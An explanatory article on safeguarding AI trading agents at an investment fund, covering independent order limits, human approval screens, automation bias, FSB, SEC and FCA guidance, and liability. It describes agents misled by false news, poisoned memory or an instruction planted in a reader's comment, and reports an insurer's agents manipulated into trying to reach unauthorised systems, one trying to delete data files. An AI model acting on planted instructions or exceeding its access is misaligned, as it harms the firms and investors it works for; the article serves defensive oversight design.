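The fund has the same problem with its daily limit of 10,000 Alder shares, because four days of false stories could lead an agent to sell the whole holding. The fund could require a person to review the first day's sale before the software allows another. The limit must also cover all the fund's agents together, or four agents could each sell 10,000 shares on the same day.

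### Checks that fail with the planner

A limit is independent of the planner if whatever misled the planner doesn't make the limit more likely to fail. The chance that a bad order reaches the market is

P(planner misled) × P(limit fails | planner misled)

If the limit relies on the same faulty feed as the planner, the second probability may be close to 1, just as two vendors that share a source tend to make the same mistakes.

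Suppose the feed reports Alder at $5 instead of $50. The planner concludes that the shares have collapsed and proposes selling all 40,000 of the fund's shares at $4.90 or better. The fund caps each order at $500,000, intending to limit orders to 10,000 shares at the $50 price. The software multiplies 40,000 by $5, gets $200,000 and lets the order through. A rule against selling more than 5% below the market price also fails, because the software calculates the minimum from the same wrong price and sets it at $4.75.

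With a correct price from a second vendor, the software would value the order at $2 million and set the minimum price at $47.50, so both checks would reject it. A cap of 10,000 shares would reject the order without needing a price. If the order got through, the fund might not lose everything, because the shares would go first to buyers offering close to $50. But if there weren't enough of those buyers, the order would keep selling at lower prices.

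Other dependencies are harder to spot. A price limit that widens with volatility loosens when a false story makes the share price jump. A position limit that takes the number of shares held from the agent's own records fails when those records are wrong, as they were in one of the *TradeTrap* experiments. The fund should list every input to each limit, including the file that stores the limit, and who can change each one.

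The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives similar advice on testing AI in its June 2026 draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It advises firms to compare a model's output with that of other models or systems, and considers this most helpful when the other system uses different data or methods.

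Even checking an order against an independent price can't reveal a false recall. If Alder really trades at $50, a sale at $50 passes every price check, and only the limits on size and position restrict the damage.

### What the person approving an order should see

Most firms that use agents still leave the final decision to people. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator, published a survey of financial firms in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

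Human approval can fail in the same way as a price limit. A manager who sees only the agent's summary of an invented recall has the same false information as the planner and no reason to refuse. The approval screen should therefore include information from outside the planner in addition to the source label.

| What the screen shows | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Sell 10,000 Alder Foods ordinary shares at $47.50 or more | The order itself |
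| 40,000 shares held, none sold today | The custodian and the order log |
| Price $49.80 at 14:31 | A second vendor |
| The sentence reporting the recall, which a reader posted at 13:50 | The original record and the fund's table of sources |
| No second source; nobody has called Alder | The fund's log of checks |
| The agent's reasons for selling | The planner, labelled as such and shown last |

The fifth line matters because a reviewer can easily fail to notice missing evidence. The approval should apply only to this exact order and expire after a few minutes. The agent has to ask for approval again if it changes the quantity or if the news changes.

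Ramasamy S, an individual who responded to the FSB's consultation, similarly recommends that firms be able to audit what a system did using evidence separate from the system's own reports. The respondent also asks firms to put human review at points in the workflow where it is practical and effective.

### How well people catch an AI's mistakes

There is little good evidence on people who approve AI agents' trades, but research in other fields gives reason for caution. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

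The radiologists had the images in front of them, so showing a portfolio manager the original evidence may not be enough. It seems sensible for the manager to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so the agent's reasons come last on the screen. The study didn't test this remedy, and reading a mammogram is quite different from checking a news story.

People also approve most of what agents ask for. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were careless. The FSB's draft suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, and rewarding staff for the quality of their oversight decisions.

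A fund can measure how well reviewers catch false proposals by adding some to the queue, with the order tool disconnected for those cases. If a reviewer approves 99% of real proposals but catches 18 of 20 false ones, the high approval rate is no cause for concern. If the reviewer catches only two, the review adds little protection.

Reviewers also need enough time. Reviewing 200 proposals at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a working day. If checking the source of a story takes ten minutes, one person can't properly review more than about 40 proposals a day. The fund therefore has to choose which orders need approval.

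### Approval triggers in the FSB's final guidance

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, and oversee agents more intensively where the risk is higher, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The guidance lets each firm choose its own triggers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the guidance's 12 practices and notes that they are voluntary.

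The June draft gave more concrete examples for agents that carry out financial transactions. It suggested human approval or two separate authorisations above a certain value, no direct access to payment systems, and a record of every transaction. Like a cap on each order, a value threshold doesn't stop an agent from making many small trades below it. So the Alder agent could also need approval for a second sale within 24 hours, or for any sale based on a single news report.

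In the draft, the FSB also told firms to treat agents as "synthetic employees" when adapting their staff controls. It dropped this from the final version. According to CNA, that version tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This is an improvement, because a new employee who found an instruction to sell Alder in a reader's comment would almost certainly ask somebody about it, but a planner may not.

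An agent can also change after the firm approves it. The final report warns that new tools or prompts may change an agent's actions and capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). If the Alder agent gains access to options, for instance, a limit on the number of shares no longer covers everything it can trade. The fund should review the limits before it connects the new tool.

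InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final guidance asks for data to be accurate, complete, consistent, reliable and secure. Yesterday's price could arguably meet all five requirements, so a fund still needs its own limits on how old data can be. The June draft warned specifically about memory poisoning. Approval triggers give some protection against it because they depend on the order rather than on what the agent remembers.

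DIGIT describes a case study from the final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

### The US market access rule

The FSB's practices are voluntary, but American brokers have had to check orders automatically for years. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or give customers access to one. They must have controls that do the following before an order reaches the market:

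- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders that appear erroneous because of their price or size, or because they duplicate other orders
- block trades in securities that the customer or broker may not trade
- allow only approved people and accounts to use the trading system

The size and price checks can apply to single orders or to several orders over a short period, so they can also catch a burst of small orders. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

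The rule also requires the controls to be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a limited exception for customers that are themselves brokers or dealers. A customer's agent therefore can't raise its own credit limit, however it interprets the news.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012, after a faulty software update made its system send millions of orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million position limit, but the SEC found that no automatic control enforced it. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its market access rule.

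While trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff made it worse by removing the new software from the servers where it was working correctly. A firm should be able to stop an agent even before anyone understands what went wrong. Stephen T, another individual who responded to the FSB, proposes that firms set a maximum time between the decision to stop a high-risk agent and its full deactivation, and test whether they can meet it. For the Alder agent, the test should include cancelling orders already at the broker, because switching off the planner doesn't cancel them.

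The market access rule would probably not stop a sale based on a false recall, because 40,000 Alder shares are worth $2 million, an ordinary order for a fund with a $40 million portfolio. The broker's limits protect the broker and the market from orders that are too large or clearly wrong, so the fund needs tighter limits of its own to protect its investors from mistaken orders that look ordinary.

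FINRA, the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers, discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. The risks it listed included agents that act without human approval or exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and decisions that are hard to trace through many steps. It suggested that firms consider where to involve people, how to record agents' actions and how to restrict what agents can do. The report didn't create new requirements, but FINRA's existing rules on supervision apply whether or not a firm uses AI.

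### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Interactive Brokers and Robinhood make customers responsible for their agents' trades. If a customer's agent acts on a false report and sells Alder at the market price, the broker has carried out a valid order, and the customer will normally bear the loss. An exchange may cancel trades at obviously wrong prices, but a seller's bad reason for trading isn't grounds for cancellation.

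A broker can't use its contract terms to escape the market access rule, because US securities law voids any term that waives compliance with it. The rule sets duties that regulators enforce, and a customer would still need a legal claim against the broker to recover a loss, even if the broker's checks were weak.

Limiting the money an agent can reach is the more dependable protection for retail customers. Robinhood does this with a separate account for agents, and Interactive Brokers lets customers set aside money for an agent to trade on its own. An agent with $2,000 and no ability to borrow or sell short can't lose more than $2,000, even if it acts on false information.

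Under the FCA's guidance of 24 November 2026, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting the FCA's rules even if an outside company supplies the agent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks. Firms must have controls that work in real time and under stress, and must consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's instructions.

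Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information to move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale. Some of these products may need the regulator's authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they change. A research assistant that has only answered questions about Alder could need authorisation once its supplier adds a tool for placing orders.

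The FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will also cover significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. If the order software refuses a sale of 40,000 Alder shares based on a false recall, the fund loses nothing but may still have to report the near miss. The log should therefore include both refused and completed orders, with the evidence the agent had when it proposed them.
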